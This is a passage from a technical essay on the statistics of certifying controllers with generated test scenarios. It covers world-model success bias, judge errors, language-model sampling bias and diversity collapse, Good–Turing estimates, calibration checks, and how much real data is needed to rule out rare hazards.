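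Other papers have found the same bias toward success. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared generated videos with a conventional simulator for 240 action sequences. A line fitted to its baseline model's results predicts 8.7% success where the true rate is zero, because the model generated videos in which failed grasps succeeded. Further training reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points and almost eliminated the overall bias.

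### Why a high correlation does not bound a failure rate

Suppose six policies fail in 5%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% of real trials, and a world model understates every rate by five points, giving 0%, 15%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 75%. The simulated and real rates have a correlation of 1, and the policies are ranked correctly. But the best policy never fails in the world model, so 1,000 rollouts would give an upper confidence limit of 0.69% on its failure rate. Its real failure rate is 5%, about seven times that limit.

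A constant shift or rescaling does not change a correlation, and a high correlation is easier to achieve among policies that differ widely. An average error of 2.41 points hardly affects a ranking of policies whose success rates range from 10% to 60%, but it could scramble a ranking of policies that all fail less than 1% of the time, which are the ones someone would want to certify as safe.

The correlations are uncertain because they are based on so few policies. If we treat the policies as random samples, the standard approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.85 to 0.998 for Tu and colleagues' six policies and 0.94 to 0.998 for Jeon and colleagues' eight.

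*GigaWorld-1* (2026) makes agreement across policies its central measure of a world model used for testing. This is reasonable for choosing the best of several policies, and it can save a robotics team many real trials. But the choice can still be wrong if engineers have tuned the policies in the same world model. Optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*. A correlation measured on policies trained elsewhere does not rule this out.

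### Errors by the judge of success

A conventional simulator can check whether the cup is on the plate. A video model produces only images, so the verifier is usually another neural network that watches them. Let f be the true failure rate in the generated rollouts, a the share of failures that the judge passes, and b the share of successes that it fails. The observed failure rate is

f(1 − a) + (1 − f)b.

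If the scenario bound limits the observed rate to ε, then f is at most ε/(1 − a).

*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* checked its judge on 24 successful and 24 failed runs of a real robot. The judge passed six of the failed runs and made no other errors, so a is about 25%. This raises the limit on f after 1,000 passed rollouts from 0.69% to 0.92%. With only 24 failed runs, a could be as high as 44% at 95% confidence, which would raise the limit to 1.2%. Quevedo and colleagues found that GPT-4o rarely passed failed runs, so a varies with the judge and the task.

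This correction assumes that the judge misses the controller's failures at the same rate as it missed the failures in the check. A judge that never detects a cracked cup has a = 1 for that kind of failure, so no number of rollouts gives a bound. The judge's accuracy may also differ on generated videos, which contain errors that real ones lack.

Jeon and colleagues designed their grading scale to separate a policy's mistakes from the world model's. If an object vanishes after a correct grasp, the policy gets credit for its progress up to that point. This improved the rank correlation with the real scores from 0.922 to 0.970. For a safety claim, however, such a rollout shows only that nothing went wrong before the object vanished. The average grade is also not a failure probability, so the scenario bound needs a separate pass-or-fail rule.

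### A proof that covers only generated images

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a generator without sampling from it. The controller steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images, which have too many pixels for existing verification tools. Katz and colleagues trained an adversarial generator to produce a plausible runway image from the aircraft's state, such as its position, and connected its output to the controller's input. The combined network has only a few inputs, so the tools can analyse whole ranges of them at once. Using this network, they proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

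For the images it covers, the proof is stronger than any scenario bound, because both ε and β are zero. For real images, the probability that a run fails is at most the probability that it includes an image the proof doesn't cover. That probability can be large even if the proof misses few images, because a run uses many. If each real image has an independent 0.1% chance of falling outside the proof, 18% of 200-image runs include at least one such image.

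A proof that covers only the images a generator can produce excludes almost every real image. A generator with four inputs can produce at most a four-dimensional set of images, while the space of all images has a dimension for every pixel. An engineer would have to extend the proof to images within some distance of the generated ones, then use real photographs to estimate how often the camera's images are that close. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes the generator method as the state of the art, and notes that there is no established way to model mathematically the range of images a system might encounter. If the training photographs were all taken in dry weather, a correct proof might still not apply to a wet runway that reflects the sun.

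## Language models that write scenarios

Unlike a generative simulator, which learns from recordings of an environment, a language model can start from an instruction alone, such as a request to describe one day's weather in a mountain valley. It can also write about hazards missing from the local flight logs. The model produces text in short pieces called tokens. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and a random number generator picks one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and at temperature 0 the computer always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures the output is random, but nobody has written down the resulting distribution of weather.

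### Separate calls, lists and pipelines with a memory

Suppose an engineer sends the same prompt 1,000 times, each time in a new conversation, with the same model and settings and fresh random numbers. The answers are then independent draws from one distribution Q. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) likewise treats separate calls as conditionally i.i.d. draws from a distribution that the prompt and settings induce. If a controller passes all 1,000 scenarios, the usual limit of 0.69% holds for the next call with that prompt. The limit holds even if answers repeat, because independent calls can return the same answer. A model that gives one answer 80% of the time will give it in both of two independent calls 64% of the time.

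Engineers often ask for a list of 20 scenarios in one response because that costs less than 20 separate calls. Each item then depends on the earlier items, which are part of the model's input. The items also aren't exchangeable, because models tend to start their lists in similar ways. As with scenarios generated in batches, the engineer can count each separately generated list as one test, so a single list of 1,000 scenarios counts as only one test and supports almost no conclusions.

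Many pipelines also delete duplicates, list earlier scenarios in the prompt, or request variations on whichever scenario came closest to a failure. Deleting duplicates alone can greatly change the frequencies. If 98% of the days a model generates are calm and identical, and the other 2% all have the same downdraught, only one day of each kind remains. This makes a failure caused by the downdraught easier to find, but the remaining days can't be used to estimate its probability.

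A weaker statement still holds for lists and for pipelines with a memory. Let Vᵢ be the probability that a fixed controller fails scenario i, given everything that came before. A running score starts at 1, is multiplied by 1/(1 − Vᵢ) after each pass, and becomes 0 after a failure. Because a pass has probability 1 − Vᵢ, the expected score stays at 1. By Markov's inequality, the final score is 1/β or more with probability at most β. So, except with probability at most β, if the controller passes all N scenarios, the product of the factors 1 − Vᵢ exceeds β, and the average of the Vᵢ is therefore below 1 − β^(1/N).

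For 1,000 passes, that average is again at most 0.69%, but it describes only the steps this run took. After writing one calm day, a model may write 999 close variants of it, each with Vᵢ near zero, however risky a fresh list would be. If the pipeline searches for failures, a low average may mean only that the search was poor. To get a bound on new scenarios, an engineer can freeze the pipeline, including its memory, and draw separately from the frozen version. Restarting the whole pipeline from scratch also gives independent tests, but each complete run counts as one test.

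### Updates that nobody announces

Separate calls follow one distribution only while the model stays the same, and a company can replace a model without changing the name customers use. Suppose this happens halfway through 1,000 calls and the controller passes every test. The 0.69% limit then applies to the controller's average failure rate across the two versions. The next call will go to the new version, and the controller has passed only 500 tests from that version, so the limit for it is 1.37%.

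*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found that models' answers drifted little on average over a few months. Parikh asked 41 models the same one-word questions in July 2026 and again in September and October, and the pooled answers changed about as much as two random halves of the same data differ. A pooled average could hide a large change in one model, though. Two releases of DeepSeek's V3 model, which share the same original pretraining, had different most common answers in 40 of 96 categories. The older release gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, and the newer one did so in 7.

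The settings requested from a hosted model may also not take effect. Parikh requested temperature 0 from 105 models through a service that routes calls to various hosts, and for 47 of them the answers varied as much as they had without that setting. An engineer who downloads the weights can control both the version and the settings. Otherwise, the best protection is to store the scenarios and date any claim based on them.

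### When the target is known exactly

Tests with random numbers show how far Q can be from the distribution the prompt requests. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. For each of 15 distributions, from a biased coin to heavy-tailed curves, they requested 1,000 numbers in one response and another 1,000 in separate calls. They compared each set with the requested distribution using a statistical test that a perfect sampler would pass 99% of the time.

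When the models produced samples in a list, the median model passed for 7% of the distributions and the best passed for 40%. When each sample came from a separate call, ten of the eleven models passed for none, and the other passed only for the biased coin. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, separate calls gave samples with a Wasserstein distance from the target of 0.15 to 0.51. A sampler that always returned 0.5 would have a distance of 0.25, and three models did worse.

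So independent draws match the target less closely than lists do, because each number in a list can compensate for the earlier ones. If the list so far has too few high values, a high value becomes more likely. But for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, the match got worse again in lists of more than about 1,000 numbers.

A close match between a list's frequencies and the target distribution is also weak evidence that the list is random. A list that repeats the ten digits in order contains each digit equally often, and Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro could repeat every ten values. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined the token probabilities inside lists from older models in *D-Models and E-Models*. In some models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, the most probable next number had an average probability above 0.9,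 even when no number should have had more than 0.2, so the rest of a list was nearly fixed once it had begun. The overall frequencies were still roughly right.

Dependence between the scenarios in a list can make the scenario formula either conservative or too optimistic. If storms should occur on one day in ten, ten independent draws miss them 35% of the time, while a list that balances its items will nearly always include one. A controller that fails in storms is then less likely to pass every scenario than it would be with independent draws, so the formula is conservative. If the scenarios are instead variations on one theme, a controller is more likely to pass them all, and the formula is too optimistic. The engineer usually can't tell in advance which will happen. Balancing also doesn't help with a hazard that the model leaves out of every list.

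Gu, De and colleagues found that when each sample came from a separate call, every model family they tried (Gemini, Qwen3 and OLMo 3) strongly favoured some options. Changing the temperature did not make any model match its target distribution. When Qwen3 was asked to pick a number from 1 to 100 without first writing out its reasoning, it always chose 42. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash were asked to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability. In 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each chose one of the servers only about 0.1% of the time. If the servers were four equally common kinds of weather, a thousand calls to such a model would have a 37% chance of missing one kind altogether.

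The errors persist when the output is a description instead of a number. Zhao and colleagues had six models each write 1,000 descriptions of a person in a coat, in separate calls, with the desired percentages in the prompt. The table shows the ethnicity results for three models and the total variation distance calculated from the percentages.

| Group | Requested | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B |
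|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57.5% | 41.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 27.1% |
| Black | 12.6% | 24.7% | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 33.5% | 28.5% | 4.9% |
| Other | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Total variation distance | | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The distance between whole descriptions is at least the distance for one attribute, so a scenario bound from GPT-4o's descriptions would need about 39 percentage points added to it. Height, a continuous attribute, also varied too little, with standard deviations between 0.9 and 5.6 centimetres across the models instead of the requested 10. In a Gaussian with the requested mean and standard deviation, 2.3% of people are taller than 189 centimetres, compared with about 3 in 100 million in a Gaussian with GPT-4o's mean and standard deviation.

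### Randomness from the model itself

Some researchers try to correct the bias without outside software. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B to simulate coin flips, with the probability of a 1 set between 0 and 100%. Llama's frequency of 1s differed from the requested probability by an average of 25 percentage points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and by 12 when it gave the probabilities of both outcomes. The best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

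Verbalized rejection sampling can reduce a language model's sampling error by having the model accept or reject flips proposed from a known distribution, such as a fair coin. If a 1 should come up 30% of the time and the coin is fair, the correct rule accepts every 0 and accepts a 1 with probability 3/7, or 0.43. The model only has to act randomly when the proposal is a 1. If it accepts a 1 with probability 0.53 instead, the share of 1s rises from 30% to 35%, so a 10-point error in the acceptance rate causes only about a 5-point error in the result. Averaged over four prompt wordings, Llama's error fell from 20 points to 6. A perfect sampler would show an error of about 3 points with 100 flips per probability.

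Another approach has the model write a random string and derive its answer from that string. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) examines such strings from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.20. None of these models used the 95 available characters evenly, and Kimi used only 29 of them. A smaller Qwen model repeatedly began its strings with the same eight characters.

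To cancel the model's bias toward some characters, Guo and colleagues have it write two strings and compare them position by position, recording 1 if the first string's character comes later in the character code and 0 otherwise. If the two characters are independent and share the same bias, each is equally likely to come later, so the only remaining bias comes from ties, which are recorded as 0. This method was the most accurate of three in 24 of 25 comparisons. But both strings come from one response, so they may not be independent. Claude Opus 4.6's results fell outside the range expected of a perfect sampler on all five target distributions, while Qwen3.5-27B's fell within it on all five.

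These methods need a target distribution that someone can state exactly, and a few lines of ordinary code can already sample from such a distribution. So the methods are more interesting as evidence about the models than as a source of scenarios.

### Do all models write the same thing?

Most prompts for scenarios have no stated target, so researchers have measured how alike the answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and scored pairs of answers by how similar their lists were, where 1 means identical. For answers from the same model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 on 79% of the requests. For answers from different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

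Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Jiang and colleagues call it a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, length and tone, which raises their similarity even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, about 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence remains after the stricter comparison, but much less than the first one suggested.

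They also dispute the best-known example, in which metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In their own sample from 15 models, 80.5% of answers used the river, and the rest were spread over dozens of other images. In the original data, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving. The river is an old and common metaphor among people too, so without a sample of human answers, we can't tell how much of this pattern is specific to machines.

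The long tail is useful for scenario testing because repeated sampling will eventually produce any rare idea that has positive probability. Changing the prompt can also shift the proportions. Asking for less predictable metaphors reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, although the number of different ideas did not clearly increase. Each new prompt defines a new Q, so the added variety provides no information about real frequencies.

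Parikh avoids having to measure similarity by using one-word answers, and covers newer models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The census gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", normally repeating each request eight times per model. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. Parikh could compare the models with the first answers people gave in an earlier study for 20 categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but only 3 of the models' 828 fruit answers were orange.

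Newer models do not consistently give more varied answers. Later GPT releases gave more conventional answers than earlier ones, while some recent Claude models gave less conventional ones. Asking for something unusual mostly replaced one common answer with another. When 44 models had to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian. An engineer who asks for unusual weather may likewise get the same unusual weather repeatedly, though one-word answers are only a rough guide to longer scenarios.

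### Where the variety goes

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then train this base model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and often on rewards that reflect human preferences. Gu, De and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to the ten digits before and after this later training. The base version of OLMo 3 7B gave no digit a probability above 14%, while the version trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%.

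Rewards can cause such narrowing even when they work as intended. A common method maximises the average reward r minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. The solution is a distribution proportional to

π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ).

Suppose human raters slightly prefer familiar answers, so that r(y) contains a term α log π₀(y). If all else is equal, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) raised to the power 1 + α/λ. With α = λ the exponent is 2, as in the earlier example of mode collapse, where squaring cut the probability of a hazard from 2% to 0.04%. Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness in reward models, the networks that stand in for human raters. These models' scores agreed less well with people's ratings among answers of similar quality, so training may favour one of several equally good answers.

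But Parikh's measurements suggest that most of the convergence happens earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer across all models was 23% in the base model, 54% after supervised fine-tuning, and 57% after the two reward-based stages. Part of the first increase occurs because a base model has not yet learned to answer questions. The base model already ranked the common answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning did not raise that figure, but it did concentrate more probability on the top-ranked answer.

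Copying frequent examples doesn't fully explain the effect either. When prompted to pick any word, the base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts, while the fine-tuned model produced it in 14% of attempts, even though the word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Companies don't publish such intermediate versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't check whether the same training stage matters in those models.

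### Pooling several models

An engineer can widen Q by choosing one of several models at random for each call. The draws are then i.i.d. from the mixture of the models, and the scenario bound holds for that mixture. Suppose one model in ten includes downdraughts in 2% of the days it writes, and the other nine never include them. An engineer who picks one model at random and calls it 1,000 times has a 10% chance of seeing a downdraught. Choosing a model at random for each of the 1,000 calls raises that chance to 86%. If all ten models omit downdraughts, the pooled scenarios will omit them too.

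It therefore matters how often models share an omission, and the evidence suggests that they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that nearly all pairs of models chose the same wrong answer more often than they would by guessing at random. Parikh found that models share even their second choices. When they name a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers are mustard. With one vote per model, the variety in a typical category was equivalent to 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for people.

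Of the 105 models in the census, 27 gave no unique answers, and the most conventional were heavily trained assistants from the large companies. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the most unusual, and 32% of its answers were unique. In a hand-checked sample of 22 of those unique answers, 15 were valid. A lightly trained model like Phi-4 probably adds more to a pool than another leading assistant does, although someone will have to remove its mistakes by a fixed rule. A few human experts may add even more.

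### Driving scenarios from crash reports and risk levels

Developers of self-driving cars already use language models to produce tests. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026), GPT-4o mini uses the text and sketch of a real crash report to fill in a form with the weather, road type, vehicles, their positions and the traffic rules broken. For 50 cases, the forms matched human-written ones on 99% of the details. A template turns each form into a program that generates 2,000 random variations for a driving simulator.

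Coverage here means many variations of each crash on four types of road. The accuracy figure measures agreement with the report, not how often such a situation arises in traffic. People also set the ranges by hand. For example, a speed of 10 metres per second becomes a range from 8 to 12. If the report omits the other vehicle's direction, the software assumes the vehicle is oncoming, because that is the riskiest case.

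Independent samples are again easy to overcount. If a car passed 2,000 random variations of one crash, its failure probability in a new variation of that crash would be at most 0.35%, at 99.9% confidence. The limit for a new crash report depends on how many reports were tested. Safa and colleagues used 100 of the 2,538 reports in a US government database. If those were a random sample and the car passed every variation, the probability that a new report's set of variations contains a failure would be at most 6.7%, at the same confidence. That limit would apply to situations that have already led to a crash, which make up a tiny part of ordinary driving.

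*Learning from Risk* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generates scenarios with a network trained on recorded traffic, which turns random numbers into the paths of several vehicles. A language model reads a description of the scene and sets the weights of goals such as a small gap between vehicles or a short time to collision. An optimiser then adjusts the random numbers to reach the desired level of risk.

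Wang and colleagues use "coverage" to mean a spread over low, medium and high risk, including rare events. They report that the method increases this coverage and brings simulated traffic closer to real traffic. The paths and speeds may well become more realistic, but a set that deliberately balances the levels of risk can't contain them in their real proportions. As with the equally tested severity levels in *SevDiff*, a scenario bound would apply only to the balanced mixture. A claim about a day's driving would need the real frequency of each risk level from traffic records.

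### Letting the model write a program

Safa and colleagues' programs use Scenic, a programming language in which quantities can be random. A Scenic program describes a distribution of scenes, and each run draws one scene from it. For the drone, a language model could write a program in which the wind speed is Gaussian with a stated mean and spread, and a downdraught occurs with probability 0.02. The model writes the program once, and an ordinary random number generator then draws the values for each scene.

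The engineer then has a written Q, which separate calls to a language model never provide. The draws are i.i.d. as long as each run uses fresh random numbers and the software samples at random instead of searching for failures. They also take little compute, and an update to the language model can't affect a program that already exists. Someone can read the figure of 0.02, compare it with flight records and correct it. The program can still leave things out. If it has no line for downdraughts, it will never produce one, but a meteorologist can check for that line more easily than for a gap in a thousand descriptions.

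The bound covers only the program the model wrote. A claim about the programs it might write would need many programs, each counting as one test. If the engineer has 20 programs and picks one at random for each draw, the full bound holds for the mixture of those 20.

Results from Gu, De and colleagues support this division of labour. Models that could not sample by themselves could often convert a supplied random number into a draw from the requested distribution. Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters passed the test for ten equally likely digits, and those with 8 billion or more passed for a Gaussian. Writing code for each draw was less reliable. The Gemini models wrote correct code, but the system that ran it started every run from the same state, so the answers repeated. Telling the model to seed the generator from the clock solved this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes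 ignored the instruction. Even with clock seeding, calls at nearly the same moment could favour certain numbers. The engineer should therefore run the generator outside the model and keep it running between draws.

Some parts of a scenario are hard to generate with a program, such as what a confused pilot might say over the radio. The engineer can draw the main attributes in code, from known frequencies, and have the model write the remaining details in a separate call for each scenario. The complete scenarios are still i.i.d., and the attributes have the right frequencies if the model follows its instructions. But the details come from the model's own distribution, so a failure that depends on what the pilot says can still be missing from every draw.

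## Testing a sampler and repairing the bound

Independent draws from any of these samplers support a bound under the sampler's own distribution Q. A claim about the drone's real valley also needs evidence about how far Q is from the target P. Several tests provide some of that evidence, but a sampler can pass most of them and still omit a hazard.

### Counting repeats

If a generator has few distinct outputs, its draws soon start to repeat. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) turns this into a test named after the birthday paradox, the fact that in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. Arora and Zhang draw a batch of s outputs, have a computer pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and check those pairs for near-duplicates. If about half of such batches contain one, the generator has roughly s² distinct outputs.

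With N equally likely outputs, the chance of a repeat among s draws is about 1 − exp(−s²/2N). If half of all batches of 50 generated days contain a near-duplicate, the formula gives N of about 1,800. A test with 1,000 scenarios would then include only about 770 different days. The scenario bound still holds for Q, but real weather is probably more varied than Q.

Arora and Zhang tested adversarial generators trained on more than 200,000 photographs of faces. For two of them, batches of about 400 were enough to find duplicates, which implies at most 160,000 distinct faces. A third needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million. The duplicates did not closely match any training photograph, so the generators were not simply copying.

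The calculation assumes equally likely outputs, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out. If one output has a probability of 10%, it appears at least twice in 20 draws 61% of the time, even if the generator has millions of others. Arora and Zhang regard such unevenness as a fault in itself. With weather it may be realistic, so the engineer should also count repeats among real days. One of their theorems also needs a correction. If N outputs have a total probability of ρ, the theorem gives the probability of a repeat as at least 1 − exp(−s²ρ/2N). The exponent should contain ρ² instead of ρ, because both members of a pair must fall among those N outputs.

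The test cannot show what is missing. A generator with ten million different calm days and no downdraughts would pass.

### Estimating what the sampler has yet to produce

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed another estimate while working on German ciphers in the Second World War. The engineer sorts the scenarios into kinds, counts the kinds that occur exactly once, and divides by the number of draws n to estimate the probability that the next draw will be of a new kind. This works because a draw is the only one of its kind exactly when none of the other n − 1 draws is of that kind. The average share of such draws therefore equals the average chance of drawing a new kind after n − 1 draws.

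If 1,000 generated days include 30 kinds that occur exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is 3%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, for n draws, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n) with probability at least 1 − γ. For n = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, this bound is 16 percentage points, so the true value could be as high as 19%. With 100,000 draws, the bound falls to 1.6 points.

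*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses the same estimate to decide when to release software, treating each report from a test user as a draw and each defect as a kind. But the estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it averaged 29.3% against a true value of 27.7%, but it was too low in 47% of samples.

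They also stress that the estimate's meaning depends on who does the sampling. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, had applied it to fuzzers, programs that test software with automatically generated inputs. The estimate describes the next generated input for a fuzzer, the next user for test users, and the next generated day for a learned weather model. If the weather model never produces downdraughts, the estimate can fall to zero even though real downdraughts occur on 2% of days.

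Böhme uses the estimate when a fuzzer has found no bugs. Any first bug would count as a new kind of result, so the chance of a bug can be no higher than the chance of something new. This adds nothing to a scenario test with no failures, which already gives an upper bound of 0.69% at a stated confidence. Once some failures have occurred, it is more useful to apply the estimate to failures alone, and *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes how to do this for "interesting" items. If four kinds of failure each occur once in 1,000 generated days, the next day has about a 0.4% chance of producing a new kind of failure.

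Changing the definition of a kind can completely change the estimate. Recording wind speed to the nearest centimetre per second makes almost every day unique and gives an estimate near 100%, while recording only "calm" or "windy" gives zero. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) notes that a driving database can reach full coverage if its only categories are motorways and other roads.

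*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates how much probability lies in states with fewer than five examples. In recordings from wearable sensors, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the state definition raised the number of observed states from 14 to 78 and also raised the estimate. With still finer states, the estimate reached about 95%. The paper reports a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions and concludes that the problem is general, but dividing almost any small dataset finely enough would produce such a figure.

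The engineer should therefore choose the kinds of scenario before sampling, based on what could make the controller fail. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton et al., 2025) labels driving scenes using an existing list of 95 traffic conflicts from a study of human drivers.

Good–Turing also assumes independent draws. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, estimate how many useful prompt fragments their samplers have not yet found. They acknowledge that the draws are not fully independent, because each sampler produces its fragments in one batch, and that the estimate covers only what those samplers could find.

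### Checking a posterior with ranks

When the target is a posterior, the engineer can test the sampler on simulated data with known parameters. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes the procedure. The engineer draws parameters from the prior, simulates a dataset from them, runs the sampler on it, and counts how many of the sampler's L draws lie below the true value. This count is the rank of the true value. Given the dataset, the true value and exact posterior draws follow the same distribution, so each rank from 0 to L is equally likely, and the histogram of ranks over many repetitions should be flat. If the sampler's posterior is too narrow, the histogram has peaks at both ends.

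The factorised fit to two gust strengths, with a standard deviation of 0.44 instead of 1, would clearly fail. If every dataset gave a posterior of that shape, the true value would lie outside the central 95% of the draws in 39% of runs.

The forward KL fit in the same example would pass, because engineers usually rank one parameter at a time and the fit gives each gust strength the right spread. But it greatly understates the chance that the two strengths have a very large sum. Ranking the sum would expose this error, so the engineer should rank whatever quantity decides whether the controller fails. A sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior also gives flat ranks.

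Small missing modes are hard to see. With 1,000 runs and 20 bars, each bar should contain about 50 runs, give or take 7. If the sampler omits a mode that lies above all the rest, the last bar rises to about 69 when that mode holds 2% of the probability, but only to about 52 when it holds 0.2%.

Flat ranks also show only that the computation is right for the assumed model. In the drone example, data simulated with straight-line drag would give flat ranks even though the real drag is curved. According to *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024), ranks should be uneven when the data come from a different model than the fitted one. The engineer therefore needs real outcomes and should rank each new measurement among the predictions for it. In *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025), every method had uneven ranks on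 a wind-tunnel task, even with 1,000 calibration examples.

### Comparing generated and real scenarios

A two-sample test compares generated scenarios with real ones that the generator did not train on. One version trains a classifier to tell them apart and measures its accuracy on new examples. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. An accuracy of 60% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. The distance may be above zero even when accuracy is 50%, because a better classifier might score higher.

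These tests are poor at detecting small omissions. If a generator leaves out the 2% of days with downdraughts and is otherwise perfect, even the best classifier is right only 51% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that accuracy from guessing, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a tester needs about 15,500 test days, half of them real. Kernel tests, which compare the average similarity within each set with the similarity between sets, are also poor at detecting small omissions, because the squared distance they measure shrinks with the square of the missing share.

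Someone who looks specifically for downdraughts needs far less data, since 149 real days have a 95% chance of including at least one, but they must already suspect downdraughts to look for them.

### What real data can rule out

Suppose the sampler never reaches some region whose target probability is m. If none of n independent real environments falls in that region, then by the formula for a clean record, m is at most 1 − β^(1/n), or roughly ln(1/β)/n, with confidence 1 − β.

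| Missing probability to rule out | Real observations at 95% confidence | Real observations at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 |

Synthetic scenarios cannot reduce these numbers. Suppose the same generator is used for two valleys, and it is exactly right for one but never produces the downdraughts that occur on 0.1% of days in the other. Its output is the same for both, so only observing a real downdraught can distinguish the valleys. A record of 1,000 real days from the second valley has a 37% chance of containing no downdraughts. A procedure that certifies a missing probability below 0.1% whenever it is given such a record would therefore be wrong at least 37% of the time in that valley.

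Flying the controller on the same 2,995 days without a failure would certify it directly. Synthetic testing still has an advantage, because a weather station can collect the records without a drone and engineers can reuse them for later controllers. But 2,995 daily records take more than eight years to collect, and the weather on consecutive days is dependent, so even that many may be too few.

Only further assumptions can improve on the limit. The engineer might know that the terrain makes strong downdraughts physically impossible, or that several valleys share the same weather distribution, so their records can be pooled. If gust strengths follow a known family of distributions, ordinary days also provide information about extreme ones. This assumption is risky, since the driving models that Cheng, Murray and Burdick fitted misjudged rare events by orders of magnitude. But Hernández-Suárez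 and Hernández-Cuevas cite a proof that nobody can consistently estimate the unseen probability without an assumption about how common the rare kinds are.

### Importance weights and broader samplers

If the engineer knows the density ratio w(x) = dP/dQ, weighting the failures corrects the estimate:

P(B) ≈ (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) · fail(xᵢ),

where B is the set of environments in which the controller fails, and fail(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The estimate is right on average if Q gives positive probability to every failure that can occur under P. In the earlier example where downdraughts make up 2% of the target and 0.01% of the output, a million draws would include about 100 failures. With a weight of 200 each, they give an estimate of 2%, with a standard error of 0.2 points.

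Weights are more useful when the engineer deliberately samples hazards more often. Suppose downdraughts occur on half of the sampled days but on 2% of days in the target. The density ratio is 0.04 on days with downdraughts and 1.96 on the others. After 1,000 scenarios without a failure, the target probability of a failure in a downdraught is at most 0.028%, while the bound on all failures rises only from 0.69% to 1.35%.

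In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) mention an earlier use of importance sampling to estimate a self-driving system's safety. They warn that the guarantee can be biased because the real distribution of environments is hard to model.

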